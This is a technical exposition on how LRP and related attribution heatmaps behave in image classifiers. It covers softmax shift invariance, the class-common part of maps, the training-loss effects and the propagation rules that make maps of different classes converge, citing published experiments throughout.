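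*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) demonstrates this with a remote-sensing image of a large area of farmland and a smaller urban area. The network gives both classes nearly the same score, but the LRP map for farmland reaches only 0.02, while the map for urban land reaches 0.18. Software typically rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so the strongest pixels in both maps get the same colour, although one value is nine times the other. Klotz and colleagues add that the difference in density makes the rescaled maps more sensitive to outliers. If a single extreme pixel sets the top of the scale, the rest of the map looks faint.

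Using the same scale for both maps removes one false impression, but it would make the evidence for farmland look weaker than it is. The farmland would appear at no more than about 11 per cent of the full colour strength, even though the total relevance is about the same for both classes. The all-class map would have the same problem, because the urban area would probably stand out much more than the farmland. Adding up the relevance over whole regions and stating the range of values next to each map is a safer way to compare the evidence for two classes.

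Rescaling can also move the zero point. If a program assigns 0 to the smallest value and 1 to the largest, A's map in the running example changes from (4, −1, 1) to (1, 0, 0.4), and a relevance of zero becomes 0.2. In B's map, zero becomes 0.4, and in C's map it becomes 0.67. A pixel at 0.5 is therefore evidence for the class in A's and B's maps but evidence against it in C's.

Dividing each map by its largest absolute value avoids this, because zero stays at zero. But adding the rescaled maps is still wrong. In the example, they would sum to (−0.67, −0.25, 1.08), which makes feature 1 blue although it is the main reason the network predicts A.

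### When a map without a class makes sense

The all-class map is unreliable even for showing which parts of an image matter to a network at all, because feature 1 has a large effect on the prediction but is blank in the map.

A better choice is to add the absolute values of the class maps. In the running example this gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 for feature 1, 6 for feature 2 and 3 for feature 3. The absolute values must be taken before the addition, because values that have already cancelled to zero stay zero. This method requires a separate backward pass for each class. The result has no sign, so it should be shown on a single-colour scale. It measures influence on the logits, not on the decision, so feature 3 still gets a value of 3 although it cannot change the prediction.

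There is some evidence that strong relevance of either sign can locate the main object in a photograph. *Heat and Blur* (2020) deals with adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to misclassify them. The researchers started the backward pass at different output classes and found that the top 5 per cent of pixels in each map were almost identical for all the classes. Even when the pass started from the wrong class of an adversarial image, the pixels with the highest absolute relevance were on the actual object in the image. The propagation rule may partly explain this agreement, and the paper's evidence for it is a figure with examples. A map that looks the same for every class can help to find the object but cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

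If the map should have signs, one can instead choose a single quantity that combines the outputs in a meaningful way. In the DNA network, for instance, all 12 outputs measure accessibility on the same logarithmic scale. Their average measures how accessible the sequence is overall, so positive relevance for the average means that a feature makes the DNA more accessible in general. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a model that predicts the risk of death from prostate cancer with and without treatment. The difference between its two outputs is the effect of the treatment, and a map of this difference shows which features increase or decrease that effect.

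Crabbé and van der Schaar also make a case for including all classes in the explanation of an ordinary classifier. They argue that picking the map of one class disregards the others, which may be inappropriate if several classes have similar probabilities. Their suggestion is to weight each class's map by the probability of the class:

$$b_i=\sum_c p_c(x)\,a_i(p_c,x)$$

Here $a_i(p_c,x)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for the probability of class $c$. If one class has a probability close to 1, the weighted map is nearly identical to the map of that class. Most attribution methods, including those based on Shapley values, are linear in the function they explain, so the weighted map can be computed by explaining the single function $\sum_c p_c(x)\,p_c(\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ varies and the probabilities $p_c(x)$ for the original input are fixed weights.

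With the Shapley values from the table above, the weighted map is (0.60, −0.14, 0). It assigns plausible values to all three features and avoids the zero sum. But the method is weak when all classes are equally probable, which is the situation for which Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend it. The weights are then equal too, so the weighted map is a multiple of the plain sum, which is zero. For a network with two classes and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted map is the map of the first class multiplied by 0.2.

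The main subject of their paper is models that have no classes to choose from. An encoder, for example, converts an input into a list of numbers that other programs can use, called a representation. The individual numbers have no labels, so a user has no good reason to explain one of them and not another. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore apply the attribution method to an inner product:

$$g_x(\tilde x)=\langle f(x),f(\tilde x)\rangle$$

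In the simplest case, this means multiplying each number in the representation of $\tilde x$ by the corresponding number in the representation of $x$ and adding up the products. Numbers that are zero for the original input contribute nothing, and large ones count more. If the attribution method's values sum to the output minus a baseline, the values in the new map sum to the squared length of the representation, $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$, again minus a baseline.

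In this map, a positive feature moves the representation further in the direction it already points, and a negative feature moves it back. A plain sum of the representation's numbers would be arbitrary, because an encoder could reverse the sign of one number for every input and change the sum's map without changing the information in the representation. The inner product would stay the same, because the reversed sign appears in both factors.

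The same calculation works for the logits in the running example, with fixed weights of 4, 2 and −3. Feature 1 gets 4·4 + 2·(−2) + (−3)·(−2) = 18. The complete map is (18, 8, 3), which adds up to 29, the sum of the squared logits. Feature 2 gets a positive score even though it is evidence against A, because it contributes to the positive logit of B and the negative logit of C. The colours in this map refer to the network's output as a whole, and a reader has to know which quantity the map explains to interpret them correctly.

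## The part of a class map that is common to all classes

Every class-conditional map is the sum of two maps. The first is the average of the maps of all classes, which is the same whichever class one chooses. The second is the remainder, the amount by which the chosen class's map differs from that average. For $n$ classes,

$$R_p(x|c)=\bar R_p+D_p(x|c),\qquad \bar R_p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_k R_p(x|k).$$

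At each pixel $p$, the map for class $c$ is the sum of a common part, $\bar R_p$, and a remainder, $D_p(x|c)$. The remainders of all $n$ classes sum to zero at every pixel, so the all-class map, which is the sum of the class maps, equals $n\bar R_p$.

In the running example, the split looks like this:

| Part | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common part | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
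| Remainder for A | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Remainder for B | −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder for C | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |

The remainders total 3, 1 and −4, which are the logits 4, 2 and −3 minus their average of 1. Applying the softmax to these totals gives the same probabilities as before, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. The remainders therefore contain everything the network uses to choose between the classes.

### Why the softmax ignores the common part

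Suppose someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}=p_c(x)$$

This works even if $g$ is different for every image, as long as it is the same for every class. All probabilities and the predicted class stay the same.

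The maps of the logits do change. A simple way to add such a function is to add the same vector $v$ to the last-layer weights of every class. This increases the contribution of feature $i$ to each logit by $a_i v_i$, and under the basic rule its relevance in every class map increases by the same amount. The common part changes by this amount, and the remainders do not change.

For example, let $v$ be 5 for feature 2 and zero for the other two features:

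| Map | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (4, −1, 1) | (4, 4, 1) |
| Class B | (−2, 3, 1) | (−2, 8, 1) |
| Class C | (−2, −2, 1) | (−2, 3, 1) |
| All classes | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 15, 3) |

In the altered network, feature 2 is red in A's map and as strong as feature 1. But removing feature 2 still raises A's probability from 0.88 to 0.995, as in the original network. Each map correctly describes A's logit in its own network. The maps differ on feature 2 because the two networks compute different logits, even though they make the same predictions for every input.

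The signs in a heatmap only have meaning once a class is chosen, but choosing a class doesn't fully determine them. A red pixel in A's map raises A's logit, but it may raise the logits of all the other classes as much or more. Only the differences between class maps are the same in both networks. For example, feature 2 contributes 4 less to A than to B in each network. Some methods explain one class relative to others because these differences stay the same.

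Maps of the probabilities don't have this problem if the method needs only the function from input to probability, as gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values do. But gradient-based maps of the probabilities fade when the network is confident.

### Altered networks with unchanged predictions

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) used the shift to question heatmaps made from the gradient of a logit. Since $g$ can be any function, adding $g$ to every logit can put any pattern into the heatmaps without changing any prediction. They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. The gradient of the training loss doesn't change, because $g$ cancels there as well.

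Their result raises the question of why the gradients of ordinary networks usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a model of what images of each class look like. One can define a joint probability density of image and class as

$$p(x,c)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a normalising constant. The softmax then follows from Bayes' rule. In this reading, adding $g$ changes how probable the image itself is, but not how that probability is divided among the classes. So the logit's gradient partly describes what makes an image typical, which is a different matter from what distinguishes one class from another.

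To test the idea, the researchers trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They added a training term that improved the implied density model in one version, a term that made it worse in another, and a penalty on large gradients in a third. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked as least relevant with the image's mean pixel value and measured the accuracy. The maps from the first and third versions did best, and those from the version with the worse density model did worst. Gradients from the two best versions also explained the standard network better than its own gradients did.

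These results are compatible with the density explanation, but they don't rule out others. Penalising large gradients, which makes a network smoother without explicitly modelling a density, worked about as well. The network with the improved density model produced better heatmaps but was less accurate, classifying 72.2 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for the standard network.

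Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. They also recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit includes the part common to all classes. Using the gradient of the loss instead does not fully solve the problem, since they show that a tiny, rapidly oscillating term can change this gradient greatly while hardly changing the loss.

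Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built an altered network of this kind. They started with VGG19, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. Its last pooling layer is a coarse grid with many channels. They added up the activations of all channels at the top left position of this grid, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit:

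$$t=10\sum_k A_{00k}$$

The altered network gives every image the same class probabilities as the original. But in the examples shown, Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits move to the upper left corner, whether the chosen class is a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities stay where they were.

Three pictures are enough because they only illustrate an algebraic fact. LRP with the basic rule would have the same weakness. The term $t$ depends only on the units in the corner, so these units would receive all of the added relevance in every class's map.

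Lerma and Lucas point out that someone could use this to undermine confidence in a model from a public repository, and that comparing predictions would not reveal the change. Further training would not undo it, because the loss doesn't depend on $t$. They distinguish the effect from shortcut learning, where a heatmap correctly shows that a network relies on something like a watermark. The altered VGG19 relies on the corner no more than the original does when choosing a class.

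### What training does to the common part

Ordinary networks also have a common part, and the usual training gives it no useful direction. Because the derivatives $p_c-y_c$ sum to zero over the classes, the sum of the class weight vectors in the last layer receives no gradient. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this from the symmetry of the softmax. If adding a multiple $\alpha$ of any vector $v$ to all the class weight vectors $w_c$ leaves the loss $L$ unchanged, its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ must be zero:

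$$\sum_c v\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=0\quad\text{for every } v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_c\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=0$$

This holds for every image and every batch, at every point in training. Let $s=\sum_c w_c$ be the sum of the class weight vectors, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. One step of gradient descent then gives

$$s_{\text{new}}=s-\eta\,(0+\lambda s)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,s .$$

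Weight decay therefore shrinks $s$ exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the training images. The same holds for the sum of the biases if weight decay applies to them.

Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction by training VGG-16 for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly and shrank faster with stronger weight decay. Without momentum, the sums would fall to 37 per cent of their value every 2,000 steps at the learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.005 used in one of the experiments.

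Momentum carries part of each update over into later ones. With momentum set very high, at 0.99, the sums in this experiment oscillated as they shrank. An oscillation around zero changes sign, so the colours of an all-class map from such a network could depend on when training stopped.

Adam does not preserve the sum, because it divides each weight's update by a measure of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradients of the three weights from one feature are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to zero. Adam's first step raises the first weight and lowers the other two, each by about the learning rate, so the sum of the weights falls by about one learning rate. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) also distinguishes symmetries of the loss from the ways a learning rule breaks them.

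The layers below don't receive a training signal through the common part either. The gradient that reaches the last hidden layer is $\sum_c(p_c-y_c)\,w_c$. Adding $v$ to every $w_c$ changes it by $v\sum_c(p_c-y_c)$, which is zero.

Under the basic rule, an all-class map that starts from the logits multiplies each feature's activation by its entry in $s$. Training shapes the features, but under plain gradient descent the entries of $s$ keep their random initial values. The map therefore explains an arbitrary combination of learned features. In the running example, the entries of $s$ are 0, 0 and 3. If plain gradient descent had produced this classifier, they would have had the same values before training, and feature 3 would be prominent because of the initialisation.

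With weight decay, the values of the all-class map approach zero, but automatic colour scaling makes the map look as vivid as any other.

In a network trained by plain gradient descent, the common part should be small in the map of any one class, although it makes up the whole of the all-class map. If the initial weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and there are 1,000 classes, the sum of the weights from one feature has a standard deviation of about $32\sigma$, while their average has one of only about $0.03\sigma$. A class map contains this average once. The common part may not be small in a network trained with Adam, or in one that somebody has altered.

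### What the average logit measures

The average logit can vary systematically with the image even though training doesn't control it. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier. They then added the same constant to all the logits before passing them to the generator. This changed the reconstructed pictures, although it leaves every class probability the same.

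For a classifier trained to withstand adversarial examples, the constant mainly affected the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. It also changed shapes slightly, and in one hockey scene three players merged into one. The effect was much weaker for a standard classifier, where some colours changed and content was lost at large negative shifts.

A generator might respond to unusual logits in ways that reveal little about the classifier, so Teterwak and colleagues also tested the reverse direction. They changed the brightness of real images and looked for the single constant shift that best matched the new logits to the old ones. If the fit minimises the squared error, this constant is the difference between the two average logits. It rose steadily with brightness for the robust classifier, but rose and then fell for the standard one. Greater sharpness also came with larger shifts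 in both classifiers, but the shifts were far larger in the robust one.

Teterwak and colleagues attribute the pattern to an inductive bias of training, since the loss doesn't explain it. The pattern may also have a simpler partial cause, because if sharp, high-contrast images produce stronger features, almost any fixed weighted sum of those features will vary with sharpness. Either way, an all-class map of such a network could highlight crisp edges and bright areas that have little to do with any class.

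### The zero point of a logit

Because of the shift, a logit of zero also has no meaning by itself under a softmax, where only the differences between logits matter. A class with a logit of 0 has a probability close to 1 if all the other logits are −10, and close to 0 if they are all 10.

Some classifiers instead apply a separate sigmoid function to each logit:

$$\sigma(f_c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f_c}}$$

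Here a logit of zero always means a probability of one half. A positive logit means that the class is more likely present than absent, as in the yes-or-no classifiers for which Bach and colleagues first defined the signs of relevance. If the logits of the running example came from a network of this kind, the probabilities of A, B and C would be 0.98, 0.88 and 0.05, so B's logit of 2 would mean that B is probably present.

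Networks with sigmoid outputs usually train with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Its derivative with respect to the logit $f_c$ is $\sigma(f_c)-y_c$, and these derivatives don't have to sum to zero across classes. If A is the correct class in the example, the derivatives are −0.02, 0.88 and 0.05, which sum to 0.91. For the softmax loss, they are −0.12, 0.12 and 0.001, which sum to zero apart from rounding. A training step with binary cross-entropy would therefore lower the sum of the logits, mostly by lowering B's. Unlike with softmax, adding a positive constant to every logit can increase the loss, because it raises the probabilities of absent classes.

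Sigmoid training makes zero meaningful in each class map, but it doesn't make the all-class map useful. In a network with 1,000 classes, nearly all are absent from any one image and should have negative logits. The all-class map, which is the sum of the class maps, would therefore mostly show evidence against absent classes and little about the few that are present.

### Measured effects of the training loss

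Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, measured how much heatmaps change when a classifier is trained with softmax cross-entropy or with binary cross-entropy. They froze trained networks and trained only a new last layer, called a probe, to recognise the ImageNet classes, one with each loss. Both probes received the same features, so any difference between the heatmaps had to come from the last layer. With a linear probe, the heatmap of a class is a sum of the heatmaps of individual features, weighted by the probe's weights for that class.

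The main test combined nine images of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid. For each class, the researchers computed a heatmap of the logit and measured what share of the positive relevance fell on the image of that class. A uniformly red map would score 11 per cent. The researchers used 500 grids for each network, made from images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence.

For a ResNet-50, a standard image network, the average scores with LRP were:

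| How the frozen network was trained | Probe with softmax loss | Probe with sigmoid loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| DINO (images without labels) | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 (images without labels) | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL (images without labels) | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP (images with captions) | 19% | 51% |
| Class labels | 9% | 32% |

The two probes classified images about equally well. Their accuracies were 75.5 and 75.6 per cent for the network trained with class labels, and the sigmoid probe was less than one percentage point worse for the three networks trained without labels. The difference in the heatmaps is therefore not due to one probe being much more accurate.

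Integrated gradients also improved with the sigmoid loss. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on the ordinary networks trained without labels, but both improved on the one trained with labels. On vision transformers, three other attribution methods improved by 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points.

Gairola and colleagues suspect that the shift invariance of the softmax is the cause. They demonstrate the mechanism with two probes that differ only by a vector added to the weights of every class. The probes make identical predictions, but their LRP maps for the class "bighorn" look very different and score 65.7 and 11.9 per cent. The test is especially sensitive to such a shift because it counts only positive relevance. A positive common part spread over the grid adds positive relevance to all nine images and pulls the score towards 11 per cent.

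The demonstration proves that the common part can ruin a heatmap's score, but not how much of the measured gap between the two losses comes from it. The probes were trained with Adam and without weight decay, so nothing would have pulled their common part towards zero, which fits the hypothesis.

But sigmoid training also changes the remainders. A softmax network only has to score a picture of a cat higher for "cat" than for "dog". The cat can still raise the "dog" logit above the average logit of the 1,000 classes, because a cat looks more like a dog than a bridge does. Binary cross-entropy trains the "dog" logit to be negative for that picture, which could also explain why less red falls on the wrong images. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights in a trained softmax probe would remove the common part without changing any prediction. Comparing the heatmaps before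 and after would therefore separate the effect of removing the common part from the effect of changing the remainders.

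## Propagation rules that make the maps of different classes look alike

Masking the other outputs makes the backward pass start from the chosen class, but that choice can have little effect on the final heatmap. It directly affects only the first backward step. After that, LRP splits relevance among neurons in proportions that are the same for every class. Under some propagation rules, repeating this split produces nearly the same pattern from any starting point, so a photograph of a zebra and an elephant gets nearly the same heatmap for either animal. This failure is called class-insensitivity, and it depends mainly on how a rule treats negative contributions.

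### Five propagation rules

Each rule is a formula for the share $s_{ij}$ of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to input $i$. The formulas use the contributions $z_{ij}=a_i w_{ij}$ and their sum $z_j$, ignoring biases. A superscript + or − means that only the positive or only the negative contributions count. The last two columns show each rule applied to the unit from the first section, with contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 2.

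| Rule | Share $s_{ij}$ | Input with 6 | Input with −2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Basic | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j}$ | 3 | −1 |
| LRP-ε (ε = 1) | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}$ | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| LRP-γ (γ = 1) | $\dfrac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j+\gamma z_j^+}$ | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | $\alpha\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}-\beta\dfrac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}$ | 4 | −2 |
| Positive-only | $\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}$ | 2 | 0 |

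LRP-ε shrinks both messages, but it stays close to the basic rule at the small values of ε that people normally use. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. As γ grows, its messages approach (2, 0), the result of the positive-only rule.

LRP-αβ divides the relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. The positive-only rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that Excitation Backprop uses this rule, as does Deep Taylor Decomposition in layers that follow a ReLU.

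Rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately can break conservation when a unit has only one kind. If all of a unit's contributions are positive, LRP-αβ with α = 2 passes on twice the relevance the unit received. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) fix this in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* by switching to the positive-only rule at such units. The positive-only rule, however, loses all the relevance of a unit that has no positive contributions. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network whose hidden values can be negative, this rule lost 45 per cent of the predicted class's logit in the median photograph.

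### What the colours mean without negative shares

A pixel's relevance is the logit of the class multiplied by a factor computed from the shares. Under the positive-only rule, no share is negative, so each pixel's relevance is either zero or has the same sign as the logit. The pixels with nonzero relevance are therefore all red if the logit is positive and all blue if it is negative.

In the running example, the positive-only map for A is (3.2, 0, 0.8). Feature 2 lowers A's logit but gets 0, the same value as a feature with no effect. In the map for C, (0, 0, −3), feature 3 is the only feature that raises C's logit, yet it is blue. Starting the pass with 1 instead of the logit would make C's map red, but the map would still contain no evidence against C.

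The same thing happens in real networks. Gibaru and Nyiri computed heatmaps for VGG-16 under three rules. Half of the relevance was negative under the basic rule, 20 per cent under their version of LRP-αβ with α = 2, and none under the positive-only rule. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, warn that a negative value at the output can reverse the sign of all the relevance below it.

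Under the positive-only rule, an all-class map can still contain blue, but only where the classes with negative logits outweigh the others. In the running example, feature 3 is blue because it supports C, whose logit is below zero. That zero point is arbitrary under a softmax. Adding 4 to every class's bias changes no prediction, but it raises the logits to 8, 6 and 1. If the shares still leave out the biases, the all-class map changes from (3.2, 1.5, −1.7) to (6.4, 4.5, 4.1), which has no blue.

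### Why different starting points end in the same pattern

Losing the negative values would matter less if each class still had its own pattern of red. In the running example, the positive-only maps for A and B do highlight different features, but that classifier has only one layer. In a deep network, LRP multiplies one matrix of shares per layer, and Sixt and colleagues show that long products of non-negative matrices tend to lose all information about where the pass started.

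Suppose that each layer has two units and that the shares are the same in every layer:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column shows how the first unit divides its relevance between the two units below, and the second column does the same for the second unit. One class starts with a relevance of 1 at the first unit, and another starts with a relevance of 1 at the second.

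| Layers crossed | Class starting at unit 1 | Class starting at unit 2 |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

The two classes start with nothing in common, but after four layers their relevances differ by less than 0.01. Each step averages the columns of $S$, weighted by the relevances, which brings the two results closer together. Here the gap shrinks to 30 per cent of its previous size at each layer.

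The general theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit. If no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are orthogonal, the product converges to a matrix of rank 1, in which all columns are multiples of a single column $c$:

$$C=c\,\gamma^T,\qquad Cv=(\gamma^T v)\,c$$

The result is a scalar multiple of $c$ whatever vector $v$ the pass starts with, so the class can change the map's overall strength and sign but not its pattern. For non-negative shares, two columns meet the orthogonality condition only if their units have no input in common. That layer then keeps the two units' relevance separate, although layers further down may still mix it.

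If the rule also conserves relevance, the number in front of $c$ is the total initial relevance. With the logits of the running example, a deep network of this kind would give the maps $4c$ for A, $2c$ for B and $-3c$ for C. The all-class map would be their sum, $3c$. Once software has scaled the colours, the maps for A and B would look identical to each other and to a map computed without a mask, even though the mask is correct.

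The theorem doesn't show how far the convergence gets in real networks, which have a limited number of layers. In the researchers' simulations, convergence was exponentially fast, as in the two-unit example. The theorem also doesn't cover rules with negative shares, which subtract as well as average. Subtracting can keep the classes distinct but doesn't guarantee it.

### Measuring the loss with random relevance

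To measure how much of the starting point survives, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance of a late layer with random numbers. They passed two random vectors back through the same network for the same image and compared the results $a$ and $b$ at each lower layer by their cosine similarity:

$$\frac{a^T b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two patterns are identical except for their strength. In the two-unit example, the similarity is 0 at the start, 0.84 after one layer and 0.9999 after four. Because the starting vectors are random, a value near 1 cannot come from two classes that depend on the same pixels.

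The researchers tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network on 200 images, with five random vectors per image. Under the positive-only rule, the median similarity in the small network already exceeded 0.999999. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, despite its negative shares. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Still larger values prevented convergence but made the maps rather noisy.

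Several methods outside LRP also failed, including guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, which estimates from data which part of each layer's input carries the signal. Of the methods tested, only DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which doesn't suppress negative contributions, stayed below a similarity of 0.99.

DeepLIFT compares the activations for an image with those for a reference input, such as a blurred copy. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate channels, but each channel can feed into the other. For example, negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange to test whether it prevents convergence. The altered DeepLIFT converged, as their theory predicts, which is good evidence that the treatment of negative relevance causes the convergence.

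The researchers also compared maps for two real classes, the correct one and one chosen at random. Methods that converged gave almost the same map for both, with a structural similarity very close to 1, the score for identical images. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. When the researchers replaced the network's weights with random values, starting from the last layer, the converging methods' maps stayed similar even after the randomization had reached some of the convolutional layers. Such maps cannot explain the prediction, because the prediction depends on layers that barely affect the maps.

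### Comparisons between classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp had noticed the problem two years earlier in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They explained how three standard networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, classified ImageNet photographs, using the positive-only rule in every layer except the first. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. All four maps were almost identical. In photographs with zebras and elephants, each class's map showed both animals.

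The same loss occurs in hidden layers. Gu and colleagues used LRP to explain eight units in VGG16's first fully connected layer for a photograph of a toyshop, and the maps were almost the same. A contrastive version of LRP showed that different units respond to different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. A researcher who relied on the original maps would wrongly conclude that most units detect the same thing.

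Gu and colleagues blame the similarity between maps on inactive ReLU units and max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small region. Both determine which units can receive relevance, and neither depends on the class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and their results support the rejection. The basic rule sends relevance through the same active units and pooled maxima, yet its maps change with the class. Active units restrict where relevance can go, but the signs and sizes of the shares of relevance determine whether the classes remain distinguishable.

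Gu and colleagues also measured how much the correct class's score fell when they covered the most relevant point of each map with a 9 × 9 patch of average pixel values. On VGG16, the score fell by 0.37 when LRP chose the point and by 0.08 when the point was random. The largest drop, 0.45, came from guided backpropagation, which is also class-insensitive. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so a method can do well on this test by finding that object and ignoring the class.

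Gibaru and Nyiri's measurements show the same conflict. For 50 photographs, they ranked the pixels of VGG-16's maps by absolute relevance and correlated the ranking for the predicted class with that for the second most probable class. They measured faithfulness on 200 photographs by blurring patches of each image. The score is higher if blurring high-relevance patches harms the prediction early and blurring low-relevance patches harms it late.

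| Rule | Correlation between the two classes | Faithfulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic | 0.76 | 0.053 |
| Positive-only | 1.00 | 0.431 |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1, with the repair) | 1.00 | 0.431 |
| Random map | – | −0.001 |

Three other rules in the study, including two new ones, also had a correlation of 1.00. Only the basic rule distinguished the two classes, but it scored barely better than a random map on faithfulness. Gibaru and Nyiri note that their faithfulness test gives higher scores to maps that cover the object, so a rule can score high even if its maps don't depend on the class at all.

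These failures went unnoticed partly because nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph, so people may take an odd map as evidence that the network is odd, and partly because the popular test images contain little conflicting evidence. Sixt and colleagues accept that insensitive maps may do no harm in some applications, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features predict the disease and the whole brain is affected.

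### Different rules at different depths

Using the basic rule in every layer would keep the maps of different classes distinct, but in deep networks it produces noisy maps. One cause is gradient shattering, in which the gradient changes erratically between almost identical inputs. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs, the basic rule's maps changed by a median of 1.5 per cent, while maps from the positive-only rule and two versions of LRP-αβ changed by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent. The noise switched some ReLU units on or off. A unit close to its threshold has positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, and the basic rule can send large relevances of opposite sign through it as soon as it becomes active.

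A composite combines several rules to avoid both problems. In the version Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe as best practice, the fully connected layers near the output use the basic rule or LRP-ε. The convolutional layers below use LRP-αβ, usually with α = 1 or 2, to reduce the noise. The first layer often uses a flat rule, which divides relevance equally among a unit's inputs. Extending the flat rule to more layers makes the map coarser, until it shows only the general area of an object.

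Kohlbrenner and colleagues demonstrate the effect with VGG-16 on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlight the same areas when every layer uses the basic rule, the positive-only rule, guided backpropagation or PatternAttribution. With a composite, each map highlights its own animal and can show the other one in blue. VGG-16 had learned to distinguish the two animals even though each training image had only one label.

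A larger test measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box human annotators had drawn around an object. The score is this share multiplied by the size of the image and divided by the size of the box, so a uniform map scores 1. The test assumes that the network relies on the object, which is supported by the finding that hiding the object lowered its class score more than hiding the background did.

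| Rule | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best composite | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Basic in all layers | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| Positive-only in all layers | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Uniform map | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The positive-only rule did worst on the Pascal VOC photographs, which often contain objects from several classes, because it tends to highlight all of them. On ImageNet, where the test uses one class per image, it did better than the basic rule. The number of classes may not be the only reason for this reversal, because the two tests also used different networks. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's poor result on ImageNet to VGG-16's greater depth. The composites did best in both tests, and the choice between a composite and a single rule mattered more than the exact value of α.

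This test cannot detect one limit of composites. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that relevance keeps its class-specific direction in the fully connected layers but starts to converge as soon as it reaches the layers that use LRP-αβ. Distant positions in a convolutional layer share no inputs, so their relevance mixes only slowly and the convergence happens mostly within each position. The class still determines how much relevance each region receives, but not which details are highlighted inside it. A composite map can therefore separate the cat from the dog, but bright whiskers within the cat's outline may be poor evidence of why the network chose "tiger cat" over another breed.

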